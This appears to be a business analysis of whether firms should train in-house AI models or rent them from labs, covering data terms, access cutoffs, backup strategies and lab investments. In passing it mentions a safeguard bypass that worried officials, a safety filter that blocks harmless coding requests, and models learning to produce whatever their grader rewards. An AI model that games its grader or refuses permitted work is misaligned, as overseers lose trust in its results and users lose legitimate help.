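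According to Anthropic's support page *Covered Models*, the data retention rule applies wherever a customer buys the model, including through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Customers with zero-retention agreements could keep them only for older models. The agreements did not guarantee the same treatment for future models, so the model's owner decided, which is the kind of gap in a contract that Grossman and Hart wrote about. Banks, hospitals and law firms found the new model hard to adopt, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of it, according to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. An adviser to companies adopting AI told Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, that many had an "almost allergic reaction".

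OpenAI saw a chance to win customers. In August it reaffirmed zero retention and announced a system that looks for misuse across related requests. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. The system warns OpenAI about the type of activity but does not send it the text. About two weeks later Anthropic announced a similar system, which stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and sends warnings to the customer's staff. More than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, helped design Anthropic's system.

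Anthropic still retains data for 30 days by default with Fable 5.2, which it released in November. Eligible customers have the option of zero retention for their internal applications while the new system rolls out. In three months, large customers and a competing lab had won most of what regulated firms wanted, without anyone having to train a model. But Anthropic may change or withdraw this option, and Willing advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also covers logs, metadata and safety signals.

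### Whether labs learn which products to build

Forlini reports that executives also fear the labs will build products that compete with their customers'. A lab can identify attractive markets without reading anyone's prompts, because its invoices show which industries buy the most tokens and Harvey's high valuation is public. A ban on training on customer data wouldn't prevent this. Owning a model would hide a firm's own usage from the lab, but the lab could still see that the market was attractive.

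Usage records are more sensitive because they can show which tools an agent calls, how long its tasks take and where it fails. Security experts told Forlini that labs may be able to learn from customers' operations without training on the data. A firm worried about this should ask for a contract term limiting the use of these records for product development, in addition to the usual promise not to train on its data.

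The rules for customers are stricter. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid them to use its service to build a competing product or train competing models. Nadella's complaint is fair, because the customer supplies the problem and the corrections but cannot freely reuse the model's answers. A firm that plans to train its in-house model on a rented model's answers should have a lawyer read this clause first.

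### When customers lost access

In June 2025 Varun Mohan, then chief executive of the coding tool Windsurf, announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to look for capacity at other companies that host Claude, and encouraged its users to try Google's Gemini.

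A year later, on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and its restricted sibling Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, including those living in the US. The models had launched three days earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to do this. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials were worried about a way to bypass the model's safeguards, but the company considered the bypass minor.

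Anthropic restored access on July 1, after 19 days. The harm was probably small, because Anthropic's other models had worked throughout and few firms could have come to depend on a model within three days. The restored model was slightly different. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that a new safety filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, and passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A firm whose software relied on the first version would have had to retest that software.

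The third case resembles Windsurf's. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. On August 28 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the end date. The contract let OpenAI cancel after a change of ownership. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because other companies run by Elon Musk had broken contracts with OpenAI.

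Cursor had 76 days to adapt to OpenAI's withdrawal, the longest period its contract allowed, but it immediately lost its right to new OpenAI models. Developers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). Cursor says OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic, and it already had a model of its own.

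Windsurf and Cursor both sold coding tools that competed with the labs' own, and each had a buyer or reported buyer that its supplier regarded as a rival. An insurer that uses a model to read claims is much less likely to be cut off for these reasons, while Harvey, which sells AI software, is more exposed. Government orders instead threaten firms outside the US, firms with many foreign staff, and firms that rely on a lab's newest model.

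### Cheaper ways to reduce the risk

The obvious remedy is to use several suppliers. The firm keeps its prompts, tools and tests working with a second lab's model and sends that model a small share of the work to find problems before an emergency. Buying the same model through two clouds helps if one cloud breaks down, but not if the lab or a government withdraws the model.

A firm that buys from two American labs is still exposed to the US government, which can restrict both. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. In March the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). A firm that wants protection from US policy needs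 at least one model that the US government cannot switch off remotely.

Contract terms can give a customer more time to respond, as the difference between Windsurf's few days and Cursor's 76 shows. They do not bind governments, but a large customer might negotiate a long notice period, a price cap and a promise to keep a given model version running for a year. It can also ask for the same data terms on future models, a guarantee that customers found they lacked in June. Standard contracts offer much less. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that lets Anthropic suspend a customer when Anthropic reasonably believes there is a risk to its services, and ConductAtlas's summary adds that Anthropic accepts no liability for suspensions.

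A firm can also host an unmodified open-weight model. The developer cannot recall weights the firm has downloaded, and prompts stay on hardware the firm controls. For files that a firm may not legally send outside, this may be the only way to use a model. Nolan reports that open-weight models already account for 29% of the traffic through a Vercel service that connects software to many companies' models. A security executive told Forlini that hosting means "trading control for responsibility", because the firm has to secure the system and keep it running.

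| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tested second lab | A dispute with one lab, a price rise, an ordinary breakdown | Government action against both labs | Keeping prompts and software working with two models |
| Better contract terms | Sudden withdrawal, changes to data rules | Government orders, a supplier's bankruptcy | Negotiation, and enough spending to have influence |
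| An unmodified open-weight model on standby | Withdrawal by any lab, disclosure of prompts | Lower quality on hard tasks | Staff and chips, or a reserved place with a host |
| A trained in-house model | The same as the standby model, with better quality on the trained tasks | Tasks it was not trained for | Building and rebuilding the model |

Almost all the protection in the last row comes from running a model whose weights the firm holds. Training adds only the difference in quality between the tuned model and its base, which protects the firm only while outside models are unavailable. Fear of losing access is therefore a good reason for a firm to host a model, but only a weak reason to train it.

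### What an owner still depends on

An in-house model replaces only part of a firm's use of outside models. If all outside labs stopped serving Thomson Reuters and Harvey, Thomson Reuters would need another model for most of CoCounsel's work, and Harvey would need one for its hardest tasks.

Both companies also built on Chinese weights, Qwen and Kimi, and Nolan reports that the most advanced open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The weights the two firms already have will keep working even if the developers publish no more. But the next licence could be stricter, and a government or a nervous client could reject a product built on a Chinese model. Western alternatives include Gemma, from Google, and Inkling, which the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026. The start-up concedes that Inkling doesn't lead the benchmarks. A firm can limit the risk by running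 its training recipe once on a Western model and recording how much quality it loses.

Firms also depend on chip suppliers. Thomson Reuters and Harvey trained their models on Nvidia's chips, and Revolut runs its coding model on them. A firm that rents chips from a single cloud company can face the same hold-up as a firm that rents models, since the cloud company controls price and supply. A customer has even less freedom if it may run a model's weights only in Azure.

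Training partners such as Fireworks AI, Mercor and DatologyAI also hold some of the knowledge needed to rebuild a firm's model. The firm's contracts should give it the weights, the cleaned data, the grading software and a record of the settings, in a form that another company could use, because it cannot rebuild the model without them.

The same can happen when people leave. Perhaps only a handful of the people who built Thomson know why particular trials failed. A firm owns its model's weights, but its employees can ask for higher pay or move to an AI lab. Nolan reports that Thinking Machines has lost several executives to OpenAI since its launch in February 2025. A firm can reduce this risk by keeping written records and having a second person run each stage of every rebuild.

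### Putting a number on the risk

A firm can start with the expected loss from losing access:

expected yearly loss = yearly chance of losing access × cost of one outage

To find what its own model is worth as insurance, it then subtracts whatever cheaper remedies would already prevent:

insurance value of an in-house model = expected yearly loss − yearly loss that cheaper remedies prevent

Suppose an insurer uses a rented model to process claims. When the model is unavailable, temporary staff and delays cost $100,000 per working day, so an outage of 15 working days costs $1.5 million. If the chance of such an outage is 10% a year, the expected loss is $150,000 a year.

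Now suppose the insurer keeps a second lab's model ready. In four outages out of five the second lab still works, and switching costs $100,000. In the fifth, both labs are unavailable and the insurer loses the full $1.5 million. The average outage then costs $380,000. If the insurer also keeps an open-weight model on standby, the fifth outage costs $200,000 in switching and extra mistakes instead of $1.5 million.

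| Preparation | Average cost of an outage | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| One lab, no backup | $1,500,000 | $150,000 |
| A second lab, tested in advance | $380,000 | $38,000 |
| A second lab and a standby open-weight model | $120,000 | $12,000 |

Compared with having no backup, an in-house model seems to be worth $150,000 a year to the insurer as insurance. With the cheaper remedies in place, it is worth at most $12,000 a year, and less if the insurer's own chips sometimes fail. The remedies cost money too, but keeping a second model tested is cheap compared with building one. Being ready to switch labs also reduces the expected loss from a price rise. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that the lab raises its price as much as it can, the firm in the earlier example would expect to lose $200,000 a year when tied to one lab and $60,000 when ready to switch.

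The yearly chance is the hardest number to estimate. Three years without losing access tell a firm very little, because even with a 63% chance of an outage each year, it would get through three years untouched about one time in twenty. So the firm should calculate how likely an outage would have to be for the in-house model to pay:

break-even chance = extra yearly cost of the in-house model ÷ cost of an outage after cheaper remedies

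If the insurer's own model costs $500,000 a year more than the cheaper remedies, outages would have to occur more than four times a year to justify the expense on these grounds. A software company might lose $20 million in an outage even with those remedies, if it has promised customers a quality of work that no standby model can match. At the same extra cost, its own model would break even if the chance of an outage were 2.5% a year, or one outage in 40 years.

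## Dividing work and money between in-house models and outside labs

Thomson Reuters and Harvey launched their own models within a day of each other in August 2026, and both kept paying Anthropic. "Investing in outside labs" can mean spending money on a lab's models, which affects how good a firm's products are and what they cost to run. It can also mean buying shares in the lab, as Microsoft and Amazon have done, which is a bet on the lab's future profits. Nearly every firm that trains a model still has to decide how much to use outside models, but few have a good reason to buy shares.

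### Complements and substitutes

Two purchases are *complements* when having one raises the return on the other, as with a printer and paper. They are *substitutes* when having one lowers the return on the other, as with a car and a railway season ticket. If V is the yearly value of each arrangement to the firm, an in-house model and rented models are complements when

V(both) − V(rented only) > V(in-house only) − V(neither)

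In-house and rented models are complements if an in-house model adds more for a firm that already rents than for one that doesn't, and substitutes if it adds less. Suppose an insurer would gain $10 million a year from rented models alone and $4 million from its own model alone. If both together bring $16 million, the in-house model adds $6 million on top of renting, so the two are complements. If both together bring $12 million, it adds only $2 million, so they are substitutes.

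A firm can still benefit from having two models that are substitutes. The insurer in the second case, for example, should keep its own model if it costs less than $2 million a year. So using both kinds of model doesn't prove that they are complements. When setting budgets, it makes sense to increase spending on complements together, but every improvement in one substitute makes the other less worth funding.

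### How firms split the work

Thomson's 5 to 10% share of the computing in CoCounsel is mainly bulk document analysis, such as reading a large collection of contracts before a merger, according to Lorica. Hron and Schwarz call the choice deliberate, because this work comes in high volume and has a regular structure and a clear standard of accuracy. Thomson is the default for this work, though SiliconANGLE reports that a customer's administrators can select another model. The rest of CoCounsel relies mostly on Claude. Hron wants Thomson to take over more of it, The Next Web reports.

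Decagon, a start-up that sells AI agents for customer service, sends 80% of customer queries to its own models, according to Constantin. Customer service probably suits this approach because many people ask the same few questions.

| Firm | Work for its own models | Work for outside models |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Bulk document review | Most other tasks in CoCounsel |
| Decagon | 80% of customer queries | The other 20% |
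| C3 AI | Coding on its own platform, documentation, customer support | Other work, with whichever model the customer prefers |
| Microsoft | Selected features where cost or the location of data favours its own models | Most Copilot traffic |

Decagon's percentage is a share of queries and Thomson Reuters' is a share of computing, so they are not comparable. Suppose a company answers 80 queries with its own model at 2 cents each and 20 harder ones with an outside model at 20 cents each. Its own model handles 80% of the queries but accounts for only 29% of the bill ($1.60 of $5.60).

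The company in this example knows in advance which queries are hard. If it doesn't, it can try its own model first and pass on the answers that fail a check:

average cost = in-house cost + share passed on × outside cost

If 20% of queries are passed on at the same prices, a query costs 6 cents on average, compared with 20 cents if the outside model answers everything. The saving disappears when 90% of queries need the outside model. The firm also needs a reliable way to recognise a bad answer, since a mistake that looks right will go straight to the customer. It can check automatically whether a refund went through, but it is harder to check whether a contract summary left out a clause.

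Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needs Opus for its hardest tasks, but it had an obvious reason to reassure them. Tenet's apparent lead over Claude Fable 5 on Harvey's own benchmark seems to be evidence against that claim, though a benchmark of legal assignments doesn't cover everything Harvey's customers ask for. Tenet also fails four in five of the assignments, so Harvey has plenty of difficult work for which it might want a second model.

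### When the two are really complements

Sending each request to the best model usually makes the models substitutes, by the definition above. If requests are independent, an in-house model adds only the extra value it provides over the outside model on the requests where it does better. That extra value can't exceed what the in-house model would be worth to a firm with no other model.

In Fireworks AI's experiment with legal assignments, for example, the open-weight GLM-5.1 passed 12 tasks on its own. When it could get advice from Claude Opus 4.7, it passed only four more than Opus alone. Adding GLM would therefore gain 12 passes for a firm with no other model but four for a firm that already had Opus, so the two were substitutes even though they did better together.

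The result can change when the requests are steps in one job. Suppose a client will pay $8,000 for a review of 10,000 contracts, with a memo on the problems. An outside model costs $1 per contract, so reading them all would cost $10,000 and the firm would turn the work down. An in-house model reads them for 10 cents each but can't write a memo that the client will accept. If the firm uses the in-house model for the reading and the outside model for the memo, it spends $1,000 and $200, leaving $6,800 for staff and profit. The firm needs both models to make money on this job, so they are complements. Thomson Reuters does cheap reading in-house and sends most other work outside, which could work this way for some customers, but the company has not published figures that would show whether it does.

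Owning a model can also make renting cheaper by improving the firm's bargaining position. In June 2026, before Thomson's launch, Thomson Reuters' chief executive, Steve Hasker, said the company had not yet decided how to use its model, but he valued the flexibility it provided alongside the partnership with Anthropic (Ambrogi, 2026, *Thomson Reuters CEO Steve Hasker on the Next Generation of CoCounsel*).

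The bargaining power a firm gains from an in-house model depends on how much work it could move there from outside labs, which may be more than it has moved so far. An unmodified open-weight model may provide much of the same bargaining power, as well as much of the same protection against losing access, so bargaining alone seldom justifies the cost of training.

### The skill to judge what a firm buys

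A firm that builds models may become a better buyer of them. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined the title phrase as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially. They argued that this ability depends on what the firm already knows, so a company's own research produces both new results and a better understanding of other people's. A firm that stops learning about a field early may later fail to notice that the field has become important to it.

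Hasker told Ambrogi that Thomson Reuters tests models roughly every week, and that these tests led it to choose Claude for the new CoCounsel and for Westlaw Advantage, a research product launched in 2025. By then it had already bought Safe Sign, the start-up whose researchers helped build its own model, Thomson. But a company can run weekly tests without training a model, and skill at choosing models may come mostly from testing. Training also teaches a company how models forget or learn to produce whatever their grader rewards, which helps it ask suppliers more probing questions. A firm that only uses outside models could hire two or three people with that experience.

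The best-known statistical evidence that making and buying go together is older than language models. In *In Search of Complementarity in Innovation Strategy* (2006), Bruno Cassiman and Reinhilde Veugelers used a survey of Belgian manufacturers from the early 1990s. They sorted innovating firms by whether they only did their own research, only acquired technology from outside, did both, or did neither. Acquiring technology included buying licences, commissioning research, taking over other companies and hiring skilled people. They measured success by the share of a firm's sales that came from new or substantially improved products.

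They then tested the inequality given earlier, with this share in place of V. They also examined whether the conditions that led firms to do their own research made them more likely to buy technology. The results suggested that the two activities were complements. Firms that drew more on universities and research centres for ideas gained more from combining them.

This evidence supports the general idea better than it supports training a language model. The firms chose their own strategies, and a well-run company might do both kinds of innovation and sell more new products without one causing the other. A licence for a chemical process also gives the buyer something to study and adapt. A rented model improves without any work by the customer, who can see little of how it operates, so in-house research may help less in using it.

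The labs' bans on using their models' output to train rivals also block one of the most natural ways to combine making and buying: using a strong rented model to write thousands of training examples for a smaller in-house one. A narrow claims model might be allowed where a general assistant is not. Labs also watch for copying. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign yet to train on Claude's answers. Thomson Reuters rents Claude and built its own model on Alibaba's Qwen, so it has a particular interest in being able to show where its training data came from. The simplest precaution is to generate examples with open-weight models whose licences allow training on their output, and to log which model wrote each one.

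A supplier can also bring in customers. Thomson Reuters (2026) widened its partnership with Anthropic in May, while it was still testing its own model. Thomson Reuters says lawyers have been able to open CoCounsel from inside Claude since August. As more professionals use Claude, more of them can reach the company's databases this way, whether or not Thomson handles any of the work.

### Microsoft's shares, licence and own models

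Microsoft rents models from outside labs, owns part of one of those labs, and builds its own models. It holds about 27% of OpenAI, and its contract lets it use OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft starts swapping OpenAI and Anthropic out for its own AI* (2026). It also sells Anthropic's Claude inside its Copilot assistant. Since July it has been moving some features of its apps to its own MAI models where those models cost less or keep data in a required location, but OpenAI and Anthropic models still handle most of Copilot's traffic. Microsoft had also been testing an MAI speech model in Teams and adding an MAI image model to Bing and PowerPoint.

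Microsoft's licence lets it keep using OpenAI's technology even if a dispute breaks out, and a company could in principle negotiate such a licence without owning shares. Microsoft's shares give it a part of OpenAI's profits and losses, which are volatile on Microsoft's books. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* statement shows that its OpenAI investments added $207 million to net income in the quarter that ended in September 2026. In the same quarter of 2025, they had reduced it by about $3.1 billion.

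The business that comes with Microsoft's shares in OpenAI is much larger. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in that quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox. Not all of this is profit, since Microsoft has to buy chips and electricity to earn much of it, but an ordinary shareholder in OpenAI wouldn't receive this income.

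The Anthropic deal has the same structure. Microsoft invested $5 billion in November 2025, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, according to the Chinese news report *微软Anthropic投资录得32亿美元收益，而OpenAI减记6亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). If Microsoft kept a fifth of that spending as profit, it would earn $6 billion, more than it invested, before counting the value of its shares. Those shares also gained $3.2 billion on paper from April to June 2026.

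Deals like this tie the investor's finances to the lab's. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) takes its figure from an analysis of company filings. If OpenAI ran into trouble, Microsoft would lose cloud revenue just as its shares fell. Its own models would keep its apps running but wouldn't replace such a large customer. The Anthropic investment and MAI reduce Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI's technology much more than its dependence on OpenAI's spending.

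### Amazon's stakes in two rivals

Amazon has made similar deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. It had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024. In April 2026 it added $5 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion upfront and the rest subject to conditions. If the labs meet every condition, Amazon will have invested $83 billion in them.

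Amazon trains its own Nova models and uses them alongside its partners' models. In 2025, it introduced Alexa+, a new version of its voice assistant, and said the system would choose among several models, including Nova and Claude. Amazon also sells Nova, through Nova Forge, to companies that want a private model.

The labs are customers for Amazon's chips as well as its computing. Anthropic trains models on Trainium, a chip Amazon designs. Having a large, demanding user helps Amazon improve the chip and persuade others to try it. A bank or law firm that bought shares in Anthropic would not get these benefits.

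### When shares and an in-house model pay off

Shares in a lab pay off if the leading labs keep most of the profits from AI. An in-house model tends to do better if models become cheap and interchangeable, because a firm can then start from a strong base at little cost and compete through its own data. A company that owned both would seem to be covered either way:

| | Labs keep the profits | Models become cheap and interchangeable |
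|---|---|---|
| Shares in a lab | Gain, because the lab can charge more than its costs | Lose, because competition cuts prices and margins |
| In-house model | Tends to lose, because outside models stay well ahead and soon overtake it | Tends to gain, because good base models are free and private data sets the firm apart |

In 2026, customers were evidently willing to pay outside labs a great deal, but not always for the best model. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to a Financial Times report cited in Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Yet among companies that use cards from the payments firm Ramp, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, took only 8% of July's spending on the lab's models, while the cheaper Opus 4.8 took 28%.

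The bottom row of the table is about right if the firm built its model to get better results from private data. In that case, shares in an outside lab protect its investment in the model. They don't if the firm built the model to get cheaper tokens, because falling outside prices then hurt the model too. In the earlier break-even example, an outside price that halved each year turned a $50 million gain into a $12.5 million loss. Such a firm loses on both its shares and its model when models become cheap. It gains on both if labs keep their profits by raising prices for customers who can't leave, because each token its own model handles then saves more.

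Shares could instead protect against a higher bill for rented models. Suppose a lab raises all its prices by a tenth and customers keep buying the same amount. The firm's bill rises by a tenth of what it spends, and the lab's profit rises by a tenth of its revenue. To get back exactly what it loses, ignoring tax, the firm needs to own

share of the lab = firm's yearly bill ÷ lab's yearly revenue

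At a given stock market value, the cost of that holding is

cost = firm's yearly bill × (lab's value ÷ lab's yearly revenue)

A firm that spends $5 million a year with a lab valued at 15 times its own annual revenue would need $75 million of the lab's shares to cover a price rise of $500,000 a year. Buying them would tie up that money and risk losing much of it, while keeping a second lab's model ready costs far less.

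A small shareholding in an outside lab wouldn't give a firm better prices, early access or a say in which models the lab retires. If the lab's shares trade publicly, the firm's own shareholders can buy them directly. A firm that doesn't sell cloud services therefore gains little from the shares beyond the return any investor could get. A firm large enough to make a licence or guaranteed capacity part of the deal might be an exception, but it should compare the price with what those terms would cost in an ordinary contract. A lab may also invest in a start-up, as OpenAI has in Harvey.

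### When the in-house model competes with everything else

A company that trains its own model takes chips and engineers from other work. Microsoft says its customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of future business by the end of September 2026, so the chips that train its MAI models could probably have earned money elsewhere.

For most firms, skilled people are scarcer than chips. The engineers who train a model could otherwise improve the search tools and harness that every model uses. Harvey's tests of Kimi K3 and Tenet suggest that changing the harness can raise a score about as much as training does. If a training project takes over the team that maintains this software, every model performs worse, including the rented ones, so the firm gets less from the rented models while it builds a substitute for them.

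In-house models still need staff to maintain them after launch. Hasker told Ambrogi that the four largest accounting firms have several times built technology and then, a year or more later, asked Thomson Reuters to buy it because they did not want to maintain software. He sells software to such firms, so he has an interest in telling this story, but a professional firm would be unwise to assume that a model needs less upkeep than ordinary software.

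Apple shows that a large budget doesn't remove the problem. It had been training its own models for years when it postponed a more capable version of Siri in March 2025, and that summer the head of its model team left for Meta. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had put the price at about $1 billion a year. Jonathan Schwarz of Thomson Reuters guessed that the same sum might be just enough to build a competitive model from scratch, so a shortage of money probably doesn't explain Apple's choice. A shortage of experienced people and time seems more plausible.

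Apple kept some of the benefits of owning a model. The companies said that Apple's AI features would continue to run on its devices and its own private servers, and Apple has its own small models that work on a phone without a connection. It rents what it found hardest to build and controls where customers' data goes. Few other buyers could get such terms from a leading lab.

A firm can also lose money by using its own model where a rented one is better. Managers who approved the project want to see it used. The model also looks almost free to product teams because the firm has already paid to build it, while rented tokens are billed monthly. Staff may then give it work it does badly, and customers get worse results.

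Investing in a lab can distort choices in the same way as having an in-house model, because the company already has a way to do the work and needs a reason to pay for another. In 2025, Copilot ran mainly on OpenAI's models, which Microsoft could already use through its partnership. That September, The Information reported that Microsoft's leaders had come to think Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was better at some Office tasks, such as automating financial work in Excel and making PowerPoint slides. Microsoft decided to pay for Claude, although it had to buy access through Amazon, its largest rival in cloud computing. Later that month, Microsoft offered Claude in parts of Copilot.

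Two practices make such mistakes less likely. The firm can charge product teams the full running cost of its own model, including idle chips, and let them choose between models using the held-out test results. It can also let customers override the choice of model, as Thomson Reuters does in its document review. If many administrators switch away from Thomson, the company's own model, the company will learn something about it that benchmarks can't show.
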